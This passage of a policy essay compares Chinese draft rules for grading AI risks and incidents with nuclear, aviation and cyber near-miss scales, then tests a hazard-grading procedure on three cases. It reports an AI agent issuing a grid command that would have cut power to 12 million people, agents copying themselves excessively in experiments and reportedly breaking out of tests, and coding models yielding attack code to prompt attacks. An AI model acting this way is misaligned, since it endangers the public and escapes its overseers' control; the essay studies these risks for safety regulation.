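(China Briefing gives the deadline for comments as 13 September 2027 and remarks on the unusually long period of 14 months. The year is probably a misprint for 2026, because 13 September 2026 is exactly 60 days after the draft came out.)

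The names of the levels could cause some confusion. In the January draft they are low (低), general (一般), relatively major (较大), major (重大) and particularly major (特别重大), and the last four are also the names of the four incident grades. An application that has run perfectly for years may therefore be rated "major", the same word used for an incident that has already done a lot of damage. The shared names would be convenient if regulators ever wanted to connect the two scales.

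Both drafts grade applications rather than discoveries about them. The grid's agent in Case B would probably have had a high level from the day its operator installed it, because millions of people depend on what it controls. The blocked command would not get its own level, but it might change the agent's level. Under the January draft, operators repeat their safety tests every year and whenever monitoring shows a small change in risk. After a "major risk event", they check whether the safety design still works and start planning again if it does not. A prevented blackout ought to count as such an event, though the draft does not mention near-misses.

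The drafts fit Case A less well, because a model that may help with weapons could run inside many applications, most of them harmless in themselves, such as a homework assistant or a recipe service. An assessor could catch the danger through the rule that the strictest result applies, but only if they knew about it, and a company running a recipe service is unlikely to test whether its model can help make nerve agents. The agents in Case C were part of an experiment, not an application, so the drafts would apply only if someone used the same models in a live service.

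The July draft would normally become a recommended standard. China Briefing points out that regulators often use such standards to judge whether a company complies with binding laws, and that state-owned companies may write them into contracts. A company might therefore find the levels hard to ignore even if no law requires it to use them.

### Hazards and tests at the industry ministry

In July 2026 the industry ministry approved a separate standard for AI companies, YD/T 7173-2026, which takes effect on 1 November. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), the institute that had tested the 15 coding models, wrote it with 22 universities, research institutes and companies. *推动AI强化安全治理能力，行业标准明确可问责性等八大维度* (宋, 2026), a report for the business news outlet Yicai, describes two steps. The company first grades each risk as severe, high, medium or low according to its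 impact. It then treats any unacceptable risk as a hazard (隐患) and classifies the hazard as major, medium or general.

The industry standard uses the same word for hazard as the incident standard does for its latent hazard category and workplace safety law does for accident hazards. A company could therefore rank an AI hazard under the industry standard and record it under the incident standard using the same term.

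宋's examples range from low risks, such as limited financial loss or damage to an organisation's reputation, to severe ones, such as a stoppage of its key business or a leak of its key data. The agent in Case B would be a severe risk on this basis, because supplying power is the grid operator's key business. The operator would surely also find the risk unacceptable, although the standard leaves that decision to the operator. The standard includes a checklist of risks and covers whether people can control a system, so Case C could fit if a company used those agents. Case A is harder to place because the examples describe harm to organisations, not to people whom a weapon might kill. The standard is recommended and does not bind companies by itself.

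CAICT has also graded models directly. AI Safety in China, a newsletter from Concordia AI, reports that CAICT rated one of the 15 coding models as "controllable" risk, three as low, nine as medium and two as high. In one kind of test, non-experts got working attack code in 32.7 percent of attempts, and 9.5 percent of the outputs could do real harm without any changes. The models resisted malicious requests to rewrite code only 53.7 percent of the time.

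This is a graded finding of dangerous capability, so Chinese testers can evidently do for hacking what Case A would require for weapons. Hacking capability is easier to measure because testers can run attack code on a spare machine to see whether it works, but they can't responsibly try out a nerve agent.

CAICT's advice on priorities is less convincing. It ranks risks by severity, likelihood and the maturity of the technology. Data leaks by chatbots in certain industries are a medium priority because they are frequent but not very severe. Loss of control of highly advanced AI is "medium-low" because CAICT considers it extremely severe but unlikely in the near term, and considers the technology immature. Case C would presumably rank near the bottom.

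The third factor partly counts likelihood twice, since an immature technology is less likely to cause harm soon. It also lowers the priority of a danger at the stage when preparation has the most time to work. CAICT did recommend long-term monitoring, and its ranking dates from November 2025, so its view may have changed. Ten months later, TC260 described models that had broken out of tests and into real systems, which makes "unlikely in the near term" harder to defend.

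### Yellow lines and red lines

The Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, which the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and Concordia AI published in July 2025, sets two thresholds for each danger rather than ranking risks against each other. The yellow line is an early warning, and a developer whose model approaches it should add safeguards and oversight before going further. The red line marks an unacceptable risk, and crossing it can lead to limits on developing or releasing the model.

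Zhang, Kodama and colleagues give "lowering barriers to acquiring and proliferating harmful biological agents" as an example of a red line for biology. Developers can check how close a model is to that line with standard tests such as WMDP-Bio, which has questions about hazardous biology, and LAB-Bench, which measures skill at research tasks. Developers are also supposed to predict a model's abilities before training it, test it before release and keep monitoring it afterwards.

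The red line is about what people can do with a model, which the tests measure only indirectly. A model can answer every exam question about a virus and still be little help to someone who has never held a pipette. The best evidence would therefore come from human uplift studies, which compare how well people perform a task with a model and with the other tools they already have. These studies are slower and more expensive than a question set, and for the most dangerous tasks testers can use only harmless substitutes.

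The two lines suit Case A better than any of the other schemes do. A developer that can't rule out dangerous skills can treat the model as having reached the yellow line and add protections, instead of having to choose between declaring an emergency and doing nothing. Anthropic did roughly this with Opus 4 under its own policy. When the Shanghai laboratory first applied its framework in 2025, it too could not rule out that most of the models it tested had crossed the yellow line for biological and chemical risks.

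Case C also fits the framework, which has thresholds for loss of control. In the same 2025 report, most models stayed below the yellow line for self-replication, but some reasoning models were above it. These results are milder than those of the later study behind Case C. The difference shows how much the results depend on where testers set the threshold and which situations they try.

Case B is outside the framework, which covers what a model can do rather than individual incidents like the one at the power company. If the power company told the developer about the blocked command, the developer might test the model again. Adopting the framework is voluntary.

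### Leaving the incident grades alone

Zhang, Kodama and colleagues want China to make something like these lines compulsory. Developers would have to adopt frontier safety policies like the one Anthropic applied to Opus 4. These policies are built on "if-then" promises that if a model has capability X, safeguard Y must be in place.

They assign this work to the first two phases of the Emergency Response Law. Writing the thresholds and preparing the safeguards belong to prevention, while testing models and watching for suspicious requests belong to monitoring and warning. They compare the testing to earthquake monitoring. Companies that rent out computing power could also look for signs that a model was copying itself without permission. The incident grades would stay the same and apply only if the first two phases failed.

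China could add the new duty to an existing procedure. Since 2023, companies offering generative AI that could sway public opinion or mobilise people have had to register their models and pass a security assessment. In practice, they prepare a set of documents and test for 31 kinds of risk, following a 2025 national standard. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues propose adding a frontier safety policy to the documents and testing for catastrophic risks in the assessment. Each policy would have to name several thresholds above the model's current abilities and the safeguards for each.

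This would have some precedent at TC260. In an early draft of its security requirements, from February 2024, TC260 told developers to pay close attention to long-term risks, including models that replicate themselves, write malware or help make biological or chemical weapons.

The plan has a clear advantage over grading each finding as an incident. A regulator could learn about a model's weapons skill before release, and the developer would already know which safeguards to apply, so nobody would need to choose a grade within four hours or run an emergency response to a test result. This seems clearly better than an incident grade for Case A, and it should work for Case C too, provided the required tests put models under more than one kind of pressure.

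Zhang, Kodama and colleagues admit that their approach works mainly for dangers that people can anticipate and measure. It also depends on good tests, sensible thresholds and companies keeping their promises, which they have not always done. MiniMax, Zhipu and 01.AI agreed at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul to publish safety frameworks, but they and five of the other 17 signatories have not done so. In February 2026, Anthropic, which wrote the first such policy in 2023, dropped its commitment to pause development if safeguards were inadequate.

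The authors take this as a reason to make the policies compulsory, which is fair, since a company can abandon a promise more easily than a condition of registration. But companies would still be testing themselves, and a developer that wants to release its model next month has a strong incentive to set the threshold slightly above what the model can do. Regulators could set the thresholds themselves, as Zhang, Kodama and colleagues suggest they might, but would then need enough expertise to keep up with the models.

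The proposal helps least with Case B. An agent that only a power company's engineers use is not a public service, so its operator would have no reason to register it. The developer of the underlying model might have an excellent safety policy and have passed every test, yet still know nothing about the blocked command. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues recommend exercises that replay past near-misses and investigations that look for causes without assigning blame, but both depend on someone having reported the near-miss.

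## How do nuclear power and aviation grade events that did no harm?

Nuclear regulators and airlines have graded near-misses for decades. The international nuclear scale grades these events by how well the safeguards could still have prevented an accident. American nuclear analysts calculate the probability that an event would have damaged a reactor's core, while airline safety staff ask what accident the event could have become and which safeguards remained to prevent it. A US scoring system for cyber incidents includes potential harm as one of eight factors. All four methods can grade an event that hurt nobody, but they depend, to different degrees, on knowing how accidents in their field happen.

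### The nuclear event scale

Experts convened by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency designed the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale in 1990. IAEA's *INES The International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale User's Manual* (2009) sets out seven levels. Levels 1 to 3 are "incidents" and levels 4 to 7 are "accidents", while events with no safety significance go to Level 0. The designers intended each level to be about ten times as severe as the one below. Chernobyl is at Level 7, Three Mile Island at Level 5, and an event in which radiation kills one person at Level 4.

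Raters check each event against three criteria and use the highest level that any of them gives:

- Harm to people and the environment depends on radiation doses or on how much radioactive material escaped.
- Damage on site covers events such as a reactor core that melts but stays inside its containment building.
- Loss of defence in depth covers failures of safeguards that had no actual consequences. (Defence in depth means having several safeguards, so that one failure doesn't cause an accident.)

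The designers added the third criterion because the vast majority of events are failures of equipment or procedures, many of which harm nobody. If raters looked only at consequences, they would have to grade every harmless failure Level 0, however close it came to disaster. Chinese officials have the same problem when they grade cyber incidents.

For a reactor in operation, the rater first determines whether anything happened that required the safeguards to work, which the manual calls an initiator. The rater then considers how often the plant's safety analysis expects such an initiator and how well the safeguards could have handled it.

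The IAEA illustrates this with a reactor that has four diesel generators in case it loses power from the grid. If the grid fails and all four start, the event is rated Level 0. It is also rated Level 0 if one generator fails a test while the grid and the other three are fine. But if staff discover that all four have been out of order for a month, the event would probably be rated Level 3, even though the grid never failed. Like the city in the earlier example, these operators were lucky, and their luck does not lower the rating.

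The manual has one table for events with a real challenge and another for events without one. Together they look like this:

| Could the safeguards cope? | Expected challenge, happened | Possible challenge, happened | Unlikely challenge, happened | Expected challenge, did not happen | Possible challenge, did not happen | Unlikely challenge, did not happen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
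| At the minimum the plant's rules allow | 1 or 2 | 2 or 3 | 2 or 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Adequately, but usually below that minimum | 2 or 3 | 2 or 3 | 2 or 3 | 1 or 2 | 1 | 1 |
| No | 3 or an accident | 3 or an accident | 3 or an accident | 3 | 2 | 1 |

An "expected" challenge should occur more than once in 100 years of operation, a "possible" one between once in 100 and once in 10,000 years, and an "unlikely" one less often than that.

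In the half of the table for challenges that happened, a rarer challenge generally gets a higher level, because preventing challenges is part of the defence and that part has failed. An unlikely challenge gets Level 2 even when every safeguard works. In the other half, where the challenge did not happen, a rarer one gets a lower level, because the plant was in less danger while its safeguards were down.

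Raters can add one level for an underlying problem, such as a fault that could disable several safeguards at once, a bad procedure or a poor safety culture. They can never rate a loss of defence in depth above Level 3, because the event only made an accident more likely. They can use Level 3 only if the failure of all the safeguards could have caused an accident at Level 5 or above. Events with small medical or industrial sources have lower caps.

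The cap makes the scale easier to understand, because anyone who hears "Level 4" knows that harm or damage occurred. But it also hides differences between the worst near-misses. A plant that nearly had a Level 7 accident gets the same Level 3 as one that nearly had a Level 5 accident, and both rank below an event that killed one person.

The manual also has a rule for defects that staff find before anything fails. The rater rates the failure that the defect could have caused, then lowers the level according to how likely that failure was. In one worked example, staff found a tiny leak in a pipe of the emergency cooling system. If the pipe had broken, the reactor would have lost a lot of coolant. Such a loss is unlikely, and the safeguards were fully working, so the rater put the hypothetical event at Level 2. The rater took off one level because the pipe had only leaked, then added one back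 because similar defects in the other emergency pipes could have made them all fail, so the final rating was Level 2.

This rule can grade a discovery as well as an event, which the Chinese incident rules can't do. However, the IAEA gives no formula for the reduction and leaves it to the rater's judgement.

Several cells in the table also list two levels, and the rater chooses between them based on how much spare protection was left. The manual says that raters struggle to be consistent at the boundary between Level 0 and Level 1, and it warns against using the scale to compare the safety of plants or countries.

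The US nuclear industry had its own complaints. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Summary of Meeting with the NEI on the International Nuclear Event Scale* (2002) records its discussion with the Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), the industry's trade association. The institute's representatives thought the criteria for defence in depth were logical but time-consuming to use. They wanted measurable criteria instead of qualitative ones, particularly for damaged fuel, and worried that a wrong rating could reduce public confidence in the industry. They also asked to see each rating before it went to the IAEA.

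Part of the industry's concern was that an event could reach Level 2 or 3 without being an emergency under US rules. Until 2001, the commission had rated only reactor events that led to an emergency alert or something more serious, and it sent the IAEA just 32 reports in more than eight years. It then began considering every reported nuclear event for a rating. One of its first two ratings in 2002 was a Level 3, for a corroded reactor lid at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio that had not caused an accident.

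The nuclear scale has a different purpose from China's incident grades. The IAEA says that it is for communicating with the public and that officials should not use it to decide on an emergency response. Countries are encouraged, but not required, to tell each other about events at Level 2 or above, within 24 hours if possible. A Chinese grade determines who must be told about an incident and who takes command. If China graded near-misses the way the nuclear scale does, a high grade could bring in officials who had nothing to do.

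The scale also excludes security events and malicious acts, so raters could use it for a mistake by plant staff but not for sabotage with the same result. A cyber scheme would have to cover both.

### Accident precursors

The NRC's Accident Sequence Precursor programme also graded the damage at Davis-Besse, using a very different method. It calculates how close an event came to damaging a reactor core. The National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004) dates the programme to the summer of 1979, shortly after the accident at Three Mile Island. A review committee had recommended this kind of analysis the year before.

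NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) gives two calculations. If there was an actual challenge, such as a loss of power from the grid, analysts work out the probability of core damage given what happened:

CCDP = P(core damage | the challenge and any failed equipment)

CCDP stands for conditional core damage probability. The analysts treat the challenge and the known failures as given, then estimate the chance that everything else needed for core damage would also have gone wrong.

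If equipment was broken but no challenge occurred, they calculate how much the fault increased the probability of core damage while it lasted:

ΔCDP = CCDP − CDP

Here CCDP is the probability of core damage over that period with the fault, and CDP is the probability over the same period without it. For example, suppose a plant normally has a 1 in 100,000 chance of core damage over three months, and a broken generator raises this to 3 in 100,000. The fault adds 2 in 100,000, or 2 × 10⁻⁵.

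An event is generally a precursor if the result is at least one in a million (10⁻⁶). The threshold is higher for some challenges, which keeps routine shutdowns off the list. If the result is at least one in a thousand (10⁻³), the event is a significant precursor, and the commission includes it in its annual reports to Congress.

The thresholds are far apart, so most precursors are minor. The NRC results for 2024 include an emergency generator at the FitzPatrick plant that leaked oil because of a failed gasket. The fault lasted 195 days, and its rating corresponds to an added probability of core damage of between one in a million and one in 100,000. Core damage is much too rare to reveal trends by itself, but analysts can use the number of precursors to see whether the industry as a whole is getting safer.

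The programme starts with reports that the law requires plants to send. Idaho National Laboratory fully screens 100 to 200 of these a year and drops about 85 percent. Analysts study the rest, adapting a computer model of the plant if necessary, and a second analyst checks each result. The plant's operator then has 30 days to comment on any event that qualifies as a precursor.

### The hole at Davis-Besse

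In early 2002, inspectors at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant found cracks in the nozzles that pass through the lid of the reactor vessel. In March, according to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Improvements Resulting From Davis-Besse Incident*, maintenance workers discovered a hole in the lid the size of an American football. Leaking coolant had corroded the steel. Only a stainless steel lining, over an area about four inches square, still held in the reactor's pressure at that spot. The hole had caused no problems while the reactor was running.

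The plant's operator concluded that the nozzle beside the hole had probably been leaking for six to eight years, according to NRC's *Final Precursor Analysis* (2005). Later in 2002, the operator found two more faults. After a serious leak, pumps have to return water to the reactor from a sump at the bottom of the building. Loose debris could have blocked the sump's intake, and debris could also have damaged the high-pressure pumps.

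All three faults had existed together for at least a year, so the analysts modelled one year. They first estimated how much more likely the damage had made a leak:

| Size of leak | Usual probability in a year | Probability with the damaged lid |
|---|---|---|
| Large | 0.0005% | 3% |
| Medium | 0.004% | 1.5% |
| Small | 0.05% | 17% |

The most dangerous sequence began with a large leak. The analysts put the chance that debris would then block the sump at 0.2, and the chance that the pumps could not keep working anyway at 0.8. Multiplying the three figures gives the probability of this sequence, which made up about 80 percent of the total risk:

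0.03 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.0048

Other sequences brought the total to 6 × 10⁻³, or about 1 in 170. This is six times the threshold for a significant precursor. The list in the 2024 description has no later event above that threshold. (Three Mile Island isn't on the list at all, because its core really was damaged.)

The blocked sump looked fairly minor by itself. With an undamaged lid, the best estimates of the risk it added were only a few in a million, because the plant would hardly ever have needed the sump. The damaged lid made the plant much more likely to need it. A scheme that grades each hazard separately would miss this interaction, and so would the Chinese Guide, which uses only the highest single measure.

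The precise result is uncertain because nobody had good data on how such a hole grows. The analysts relied on experts' judgement for the basic conditions and growth rates. They could not calculate a proper margin of error, so they varied their assumptions to see how the result changed. With the damaged lid, the results ran from around 5 in 1,000 to nearly 1 in 10, depending on how likely the sump was to fail. Even the lowest result would have counted as significant, so the grade was much more reliable than the exact number.

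The analysis was also slow. The NRC finished it in January 2005, almost three years after the discovery, whereas the event had its Level 3 rating on the international scale within months. To decide how closely to inspect a plant after an event, the commission uses a quicker assessment that analysts are supposed to complete within several days. Even this would be too slow for a Chinese operator with four hours to report.

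The scores cover only the dangers included in the plant models. According to the NRC description, most of the models still leave out fires and floods inside the plant, so analysts have to consider those separately, often without exact numbers. The commission added earthquakes for all plants in 2017 and high winds in 2020. An old fault and a new one with the same score may not be equally dangerous, because analysts counted fewer dangers for the old one. The programme also leaves out security events.

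### Aviation's Event Risk Classification

An airline can't build a computer model for every worrying report from a pilot. Between 2007 and 2010, an industry working group called Aviation Risk Management Solutions (ARMS) developed a simpler method, Event Risk Classification. The United Nations' aviation agency, ICAO (2024), describes this method as reactive, meaning it starts from an event that has already happened. The group had a separate method for assessing wider safety issues.

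The group was unhappy with the usual way of rating events, which combined severity and likelihood in a table. Its members illustrated the problem with a fictitious landing in which a jet with 110 passengers nearly runs off the end of the runway because a maintenance error has weakened its brakes. The only damage is a few blown tyres. It isn't obvious whether the rater should assess the blown tyres, which are trivial and have already happened, or a crash, which would have been terrible but whose likelihood nobody knows.

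Event Risk Classification replaces severity and likelihood with two more specific questions:

1. If the event had become an accident, what would the most credible accident have been?
2. How effective were the remaining barriers between the event and that accident?

The answers lead to a score. These numbers come from an early version of the matrix in ARMS (2008):

| Most credible accident | Barriers effective | Barriers limited | Barriers minimal | Barriers not effective |
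|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic, such as the loss of the aircraft | 30 | 100 | 300 | 1,000 |
| Major, such as one or two deaths | 10 | 30 | 100 | 300 |
| Minor injuries or damage | 3 | 10 | 30 | 100 |
| No accident possible | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The score rises about threefold for each step towards a worse accident or weaker barriers. An event that could have killed everyone on board scores only 30 if effective barriers remained, the same as an event that could have caused minor injuries and had minimal barriers left.

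The second answer covers only barriers that had not failed. Nisula (2010) lists the barriers against a fire in an aircraft lavatory: a ban on smoking, a smoke detector, a fire-resistant waste container, an extinguisher and cabin materials that don't give off poisonous fumes. If a passenger smokes anyway and sets fire to the waste, the ban has failed and no longer counts. The other four might still work. If the detector was also broken and a flight attendant happened to smell smoke, the rater should be much less reassured.

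In the landing example, a jet that leaves the runway at speed could easily break up or catch fire, so the most credible accident is arguably catastrophic. The checks on the maintenance work had failed and the brakes were weak. Only the pilots' skill and the last few metres of runway remained, so the remaining protection was minimal and the score is 300.

A second rater might think that the jet would have left the runway slowly and killed one or two people at most. This rater might also rate the barriers as limited, because the pilots could still have slowed the aircraft with the engines, which gives a score of 30. One score is ten times the other, though neither rater has made an obvious mistake.

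The group designed the method partly to reduce this kind of subjectivity, and two specific questions should help somewhat. But the raters still know how the event ended, and Baron and Hershey's results on outcome bias suggest that they may overrate a barrier because it held.

*Event Risk Assessment Methodologies* (Chakib, 2021) explains that the score measures the risk of one event and does not replace a full safety assessment. A score of 300 means the airline should look urgently at this landing, but the airline still has to find out whether its other jets have the same brake problem. In the early ARMS process, staff first checked whether an event needed urgent action, then included the event when they analyzed trends and assessed wider safety issues.

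The European Union later wrote a similar method into law. *The common European risk classification scheme* (2020), from the EU's aviation safety agency (EASA), reproduces the rules. The assessor identifies the most likely type of accident the event could have become, then categorizes the potential loss of life based on the size of the aircraft and how close it was to populated areas. The assessor then uses a matrix to combine this severity with a probability and get the score.

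Using the size of the aircraft should reduce disagreement, because anyone can look it up. The two raters of the landing would no longer need to guess how many of the 110 passengers would have died. They could still disagree about the type of accident and its probability.

### The US scoring system for cyber incidents

The US cybersecurity agency, CISA, applies some of the same thinking to cyber incidents. Its *Federal Incident Notification Guidelines* list eight factors that the agency assesses: functional impact, information impact, recoverability, the location of the activity, the activity itself, the attacker, the dependence of other sectors, and "potential impact". The first three mostly concern what an incident has already done, while potential impact concerns what it could do.

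As *Cyber Incident Classification in the OSCE Region* describes it, each factor has a weight, and the result is a weighted average between 0 and 100:

score = (w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + w₈s₈) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + w₈)

Each s is the score for one factor and each w is its weight. The result determines the incident's priority, from white (negligible) to black (emergency).

Suppose an intruder has reached the controls of a city's water supply but has not touched anything. Functional impact, information impact and recoverability all score 0, because there is nothing to repair. The location, the dependence of other sectors and the potential impact each score 100, and the intruder's identity and activity each score 50. With equal weights, assumed here for simplicity, the eight scores average 50. If potential impact scored 0, the average would be 37.5.

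The forecast therefore affects the result but can't decide it alone. With equal weights, even a potential catastrophe adds only 12.5 points, and every harm that has not happened yet lowers the average. The nuclear scale and the Chinese Guide both use the highest result instead, so a low score on one measure never offsets a high score on another. Averaging limits the effect of any single forecast, including one that is very alarming and correct as well as one that is wrong.

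The agency's own analysts, rather than the organisation that reports an incident, assess the attacker, how much other sectors depend on the system, and the potential impact. This seems sensible, because a water company, for example, may know little about the first two and has a reason to underestimate the harm it might have caused.

Outsiders can't easily check the scores. NCCIC, the government centre that ran the system, published a version called the *NCISS Incident Scoring Demo*, but its settings are invented and differ from the official ones. The centre recommends that organisations adapt the options and values to their own needs, so two organisations could follow the method correctly and give the same incident different scores.

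NCCIC built its system to rank incidents. The security company LIFARS (2018) noted that the score is not an absolute measure and that the system did not account for several break-ins at once, which staff had to handle themselves. The same intruder in the controls of ten water companies is probably much more than ten times as worrying as an intruder in one, because all ten could fail on the same day and have nobody to borrow water or engineers from.

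The US *National Cyber Incident Response Plan* compares cyber incidents with a disaster scale that also considers potential harm. The scale's description of a very serious event refers to its "actual or potential impact" on public health, welfare and infrastructure.

### Accident sequences, barriers and failure data

The nuclear methods work because engineers know many of the ways a reactor can fail. They have written down sequences of failures, such as a large leak followed by a blocked sump, and can check what else would have had to go wrong in each sequence for an event to become an accident. Airline staff use similar but less formal knowledge when they name the most credible accident an event could have led to. Someone who had never heard of an aircraft running off a runway might treat the blown tyres as only a maintenance problem.

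The methods also require barriers that people can identify and test. Counting them is useful only if they fail independently. Suppose each of four generators fails to start once in 100 attempts. If the failures are independent, all four will fail together only once in 100 million:

(1/100)⁴ = 1/100,000,000

But if a single fault can disable all four generators and occurs once in 1,000 attempts, the risk of losing all four is about 1 in 1,000. The other three generators add very little protection against that fault.

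In another worked example from the nuclear manual, an electrical fault cut a reactor off from the grid and caused a voltage surge. The surge knocked out two of the plant's four backup power units, which stopped two of the four emergency generators from connecting. The remaining equipment cooled the reactor easily, so the basic rating was Level 1. However, investigators found that the same surge could easily have knocked out all four units. The rating went up to Level 2 because the units shared this weakness.

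Failure data is the hardest of the three to get. A plant would have to run for thousands of years before its own records could show that something happens once in 10,000 years, so engineers have to combine records from many plants with tests of individual parts and calculations of how the parts work together. The precursor programme's first major report covered ten years of events across the industry. AI developers have no comparable history for agents or dangerous capabilities.

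The methods differ a lot in how much data they need. The precursor programme needs a probability for every step. The nuclear scale needs only a rough idea of how often a challenge occurs, and a rater can be wrong by a factor of five without necessarily changing the level. Event Risk Classification needs no failure rate, though someone still has to judge how good the barriers were. An airline can therefore use it for a type of event it has never seen, if its staff can recognise the accident that might have followed.

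## How could a forward-looking grade for AI hazards be worked out?

The simplest way to grade a hazard before it causes harm is to multiply the harm it could do by the probability of that harm, then compare the result with China's existing thresholds. But the probability of most AI harms is so uncertain that the result could fall into any of the four grades. Raters can avoid some of this uncertainty by counting the barriers between the hazard and the harm, as nuclear and aviation safety staff do. This works much better for a blocked command than for a tendency researchers have seen only in a laboratory.

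### Expected loss

The Grading Guide's thresholds for direct economic loss are RMB 5 million (relatively major), RMB 20 million (major) and RMB 100 million (particularly major). Suppose an AI hazard could do RMB 100 billion of damage, or about $14 billion:

expected loss = probability × RMB 100 billion

| Probability | Expected loss | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | RMB 100 million | Particularly major |
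| 1 in 10,000 | RMB 10 million | Relatively major |
| 1 in 100,000 | RMB 1 million | General |

An estimate that is wrong by a factor of 100 therefore spans the whole scale. Even an error slightly above a factor of 20 can span it, because the highest threshold is only 20 times the lowest. The NRC's analysts had a computer model of the Davis-Besse plant and almost three years, yet their results for the damaged lid still varied by about that much. Nobody has a comparable model of how an AI system might help start an epidemic.

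The grade also depends on the period the rater chooses. A 1 in 50,000 chance each month gives an expected monthly loss of RMB 2 million, which rates as general. Over a year, the same hazard has a chance of about 1 in 4,000 and an expected loss of RMB 24 million, which rates as major.

For the largest harms, almost any probability gives the top grade. A loss of RMB 100 trillion, somewhat less than China's annual economic output, would count as particularly major at a probability of only one in a million. Anyone who couldn't rule out a one-in-a-million chance of losing control of AI would have to permanently give every advanced model the highest grade.

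Officials can avoid this by giving unlikely harms low priority, roughly as the government-affiliated institute CAICT did when it ranked loss of control "medium-low". According to AI Safety in China, CAICT reserved high priority for risks that are severe, likely and already present in current systems. But if a danger can't rank highly until it appears in current systems, it may get attention very late, so this kind of ranking is fairly close to grading by consequences.

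Expected harm works better for Case B, the blocked command to the power grid, because the operator knows how many people the command would have cut off. The rest depends on how often the permission check fails:

| Dangerous commands the check misses | Expected number of people cut off | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 1.2 million | Major |
| 1 in 100 | 120,000 | Relatively major |
| 1 in 1,000 | 12,000 | General |

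Engineers could find out which row applies by sending the check several thousand dangerous commands in a simulation, but they couldn't do this within an hour of the event. The table also covers only one command, and the agent may issue more.

### Counting barriers

A rater can also work in steps, without estimating a numerical probability. The procedure below is an illustration that no regulator uses. It uses ideas from the nuclear scale and aviation's Event Risk Classification, and assigns one of the four Chinese grades.

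1. Assume that every barrier fails. Trace the worst outcome that the evidence supports, step by step, and grade it under the Guide as if it had happened. This is the starting grade, from 1 (general) to 4 (particularly major).
2. Take off one grade for each barrier that still works. A barrier counts only if someone has tested it, if it is switched on where the hazard is, and if it wouldn't fail for the same reason as a barrier already counted.
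3. Add one grade if the hazard can still reach many people or systems, or if nobody could undo the harm. If both are true, still add only one, because irreversible harm usually has a high starting grade already.
4. If the starting grade is major or above and the evidence is weak, don't let the result fall below relatively major.

In symbols:

grade = max(F, min(4, S − B + X))

S is the starting grade and B is the number of barriers that count. X is 1 if the third step applies and 0 if it doesn't. F is the floor, 2 if the fourth step applies and 1 otherwise.

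The floor is set at "relatively major" because that is the lowest grade an operator must report. Without the floor, a developer that had hardly tested its model could justify a low grade by saying it had found nothing definite.

The second step still contains a rough probability. The Guide's thresholds for people affected rise tenfold from grade to grade, so taking off one grade for a barrier assumes that it stops at least nine in ten attempts. Many AI safeguards stop a much smaller share. AI Safety in China reports that the coding models CAICT tested rejected fewer than 40 percent of advanced prompt attacks, which are requests worded to get around a model's refusals. A barrier that lets through more than 60 percent of attacks reduces the danger by less than half and shouldn't lower the grade.

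On the other hand, a permission check that misses only one command in 100 should arguably count for two steps. Under the procedure it counts for one, partly because people tend to overrate a barrier that has just worked.

### Two raters, three cases

Suppose a cautious rater and a relaxed rater both apply the procedure honestly. They get these results:

| Case | Rater | Start | Barriers | Exposed or irreversible | Result |
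|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: possible weapons skills | Cautious | 4 | −2 | +1 | Major |
| A: possible weapons skills | Relaxed | 4 | −4 | +1 | Relatively major (floor) |
| B: blocked grid command | Cautious | 4 | −1 | +1 | Particularly major |
| B: blocked grid command | Relaxed | 4 | −2 | +1 | Major |
| C: excessive copying | Cautious | 4 | −1 | +1 | Particularly major |
| C: excessive copying | Relaxed | 2 | −1 | 0 | General |

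Case B is the easiest to grade. Both raters start at the "particularly major" grade because 12 million people would have lost power. Both lower it by one grade for the permission check and raise it by one because the agent is still connected. They differ over a second barrier that the operator believes would have caught the command. The relaxed rater counts it because of an old test report, but the cautious rater wants proof that it was working that day.

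This disagreement has little effect on reporting. The top two grades have the same deadlines, so the national authorities would hear about the command within 90 minutes either way. Once the operator disconnects the agent, the extra grade for exposure no longer applies and both results fall by one grade. Officials might like having the grade fall as the emergency comes under control.

In Case A the worst outcome is that Claude Opus 4 helps someone make a nerve agent and many people die. Both raters judge that a chemical attack would be particularly major under the Guide's broad final condition. The relaxed rater counts four barriers: the model's training to refuse, separate classifiers that screen inputs and outputs, and legal controls on the chemicals. These would lower the grade to general, but the evidence is weak, so the floor raises it to relatively major.

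The cautious rater thinks one cleverly disguised request might get past both classifiers, so they count them as a single barrier, and they do not count the refusals. The controls on chemicals are a second barrier, which makes the grade major. Without Anthropic's classifiers, it would have been particularly major. The two raters' grades lead to different treatment because reports on relatively major incidents stop at the province, while reports on major ones go on to Beijing.

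Either grade looks high, given that Anthropic had "not yet determined" whether the danger existed. The procedure starts from the worst outcome and does not lower the grade for the chance that the model lacks the skill. A rater could lower it to reflect that doubt, but deciding by how much would require estimating a probability, which the procedure was meant to avoid.

The grading works badly in Case C because the two raters grade different things. The relaxed rater grades the experiment. Agents that start too many copies could overload the service they manage, which might be a relatively major incident at a hospital, and this rater takes off one grade because the test cluster is isolated. The cautious rater grades the models, many of which companies already run outside the laboratory. This rater reasons that the extra copies could lead to a model spreading across machines that nobody controls,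 then takes off one grade because cloud companies limit customers' accounts.

The two raters' grades are at opposite ends of the scale, so the ordinal method has the same problem here as expected loss. A rule could settle whether they should grade the experiment or the models, but not whether starting extra copies leads to escape, which is a scientific question. The relaxed rater has the better argument for now, because no agent in the trials moved itself to outside machines.

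### Incidents as damage to a safety case

Another approach is to decide in advance which findings would be cause for concern. Ortega (2025), in *AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, proposes that AI providers write a "national security case" before they release a frontier model. This is a type of safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. It makes a broad claim, such as that the model poses no unacceptable cyber threat, and supports it with narrower claims, such as that the model can't help a technically skilled person who isn't a security expert find and exploit software flaws. Test results and other evidence support the narrower claims.

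An incident is then "any event which weakens a claim made in a national security case", even if nobody is hurt. If testers find after release that the model can guide a non-expert through an attack, the finding weakens that claim and the provider has an incident to report.

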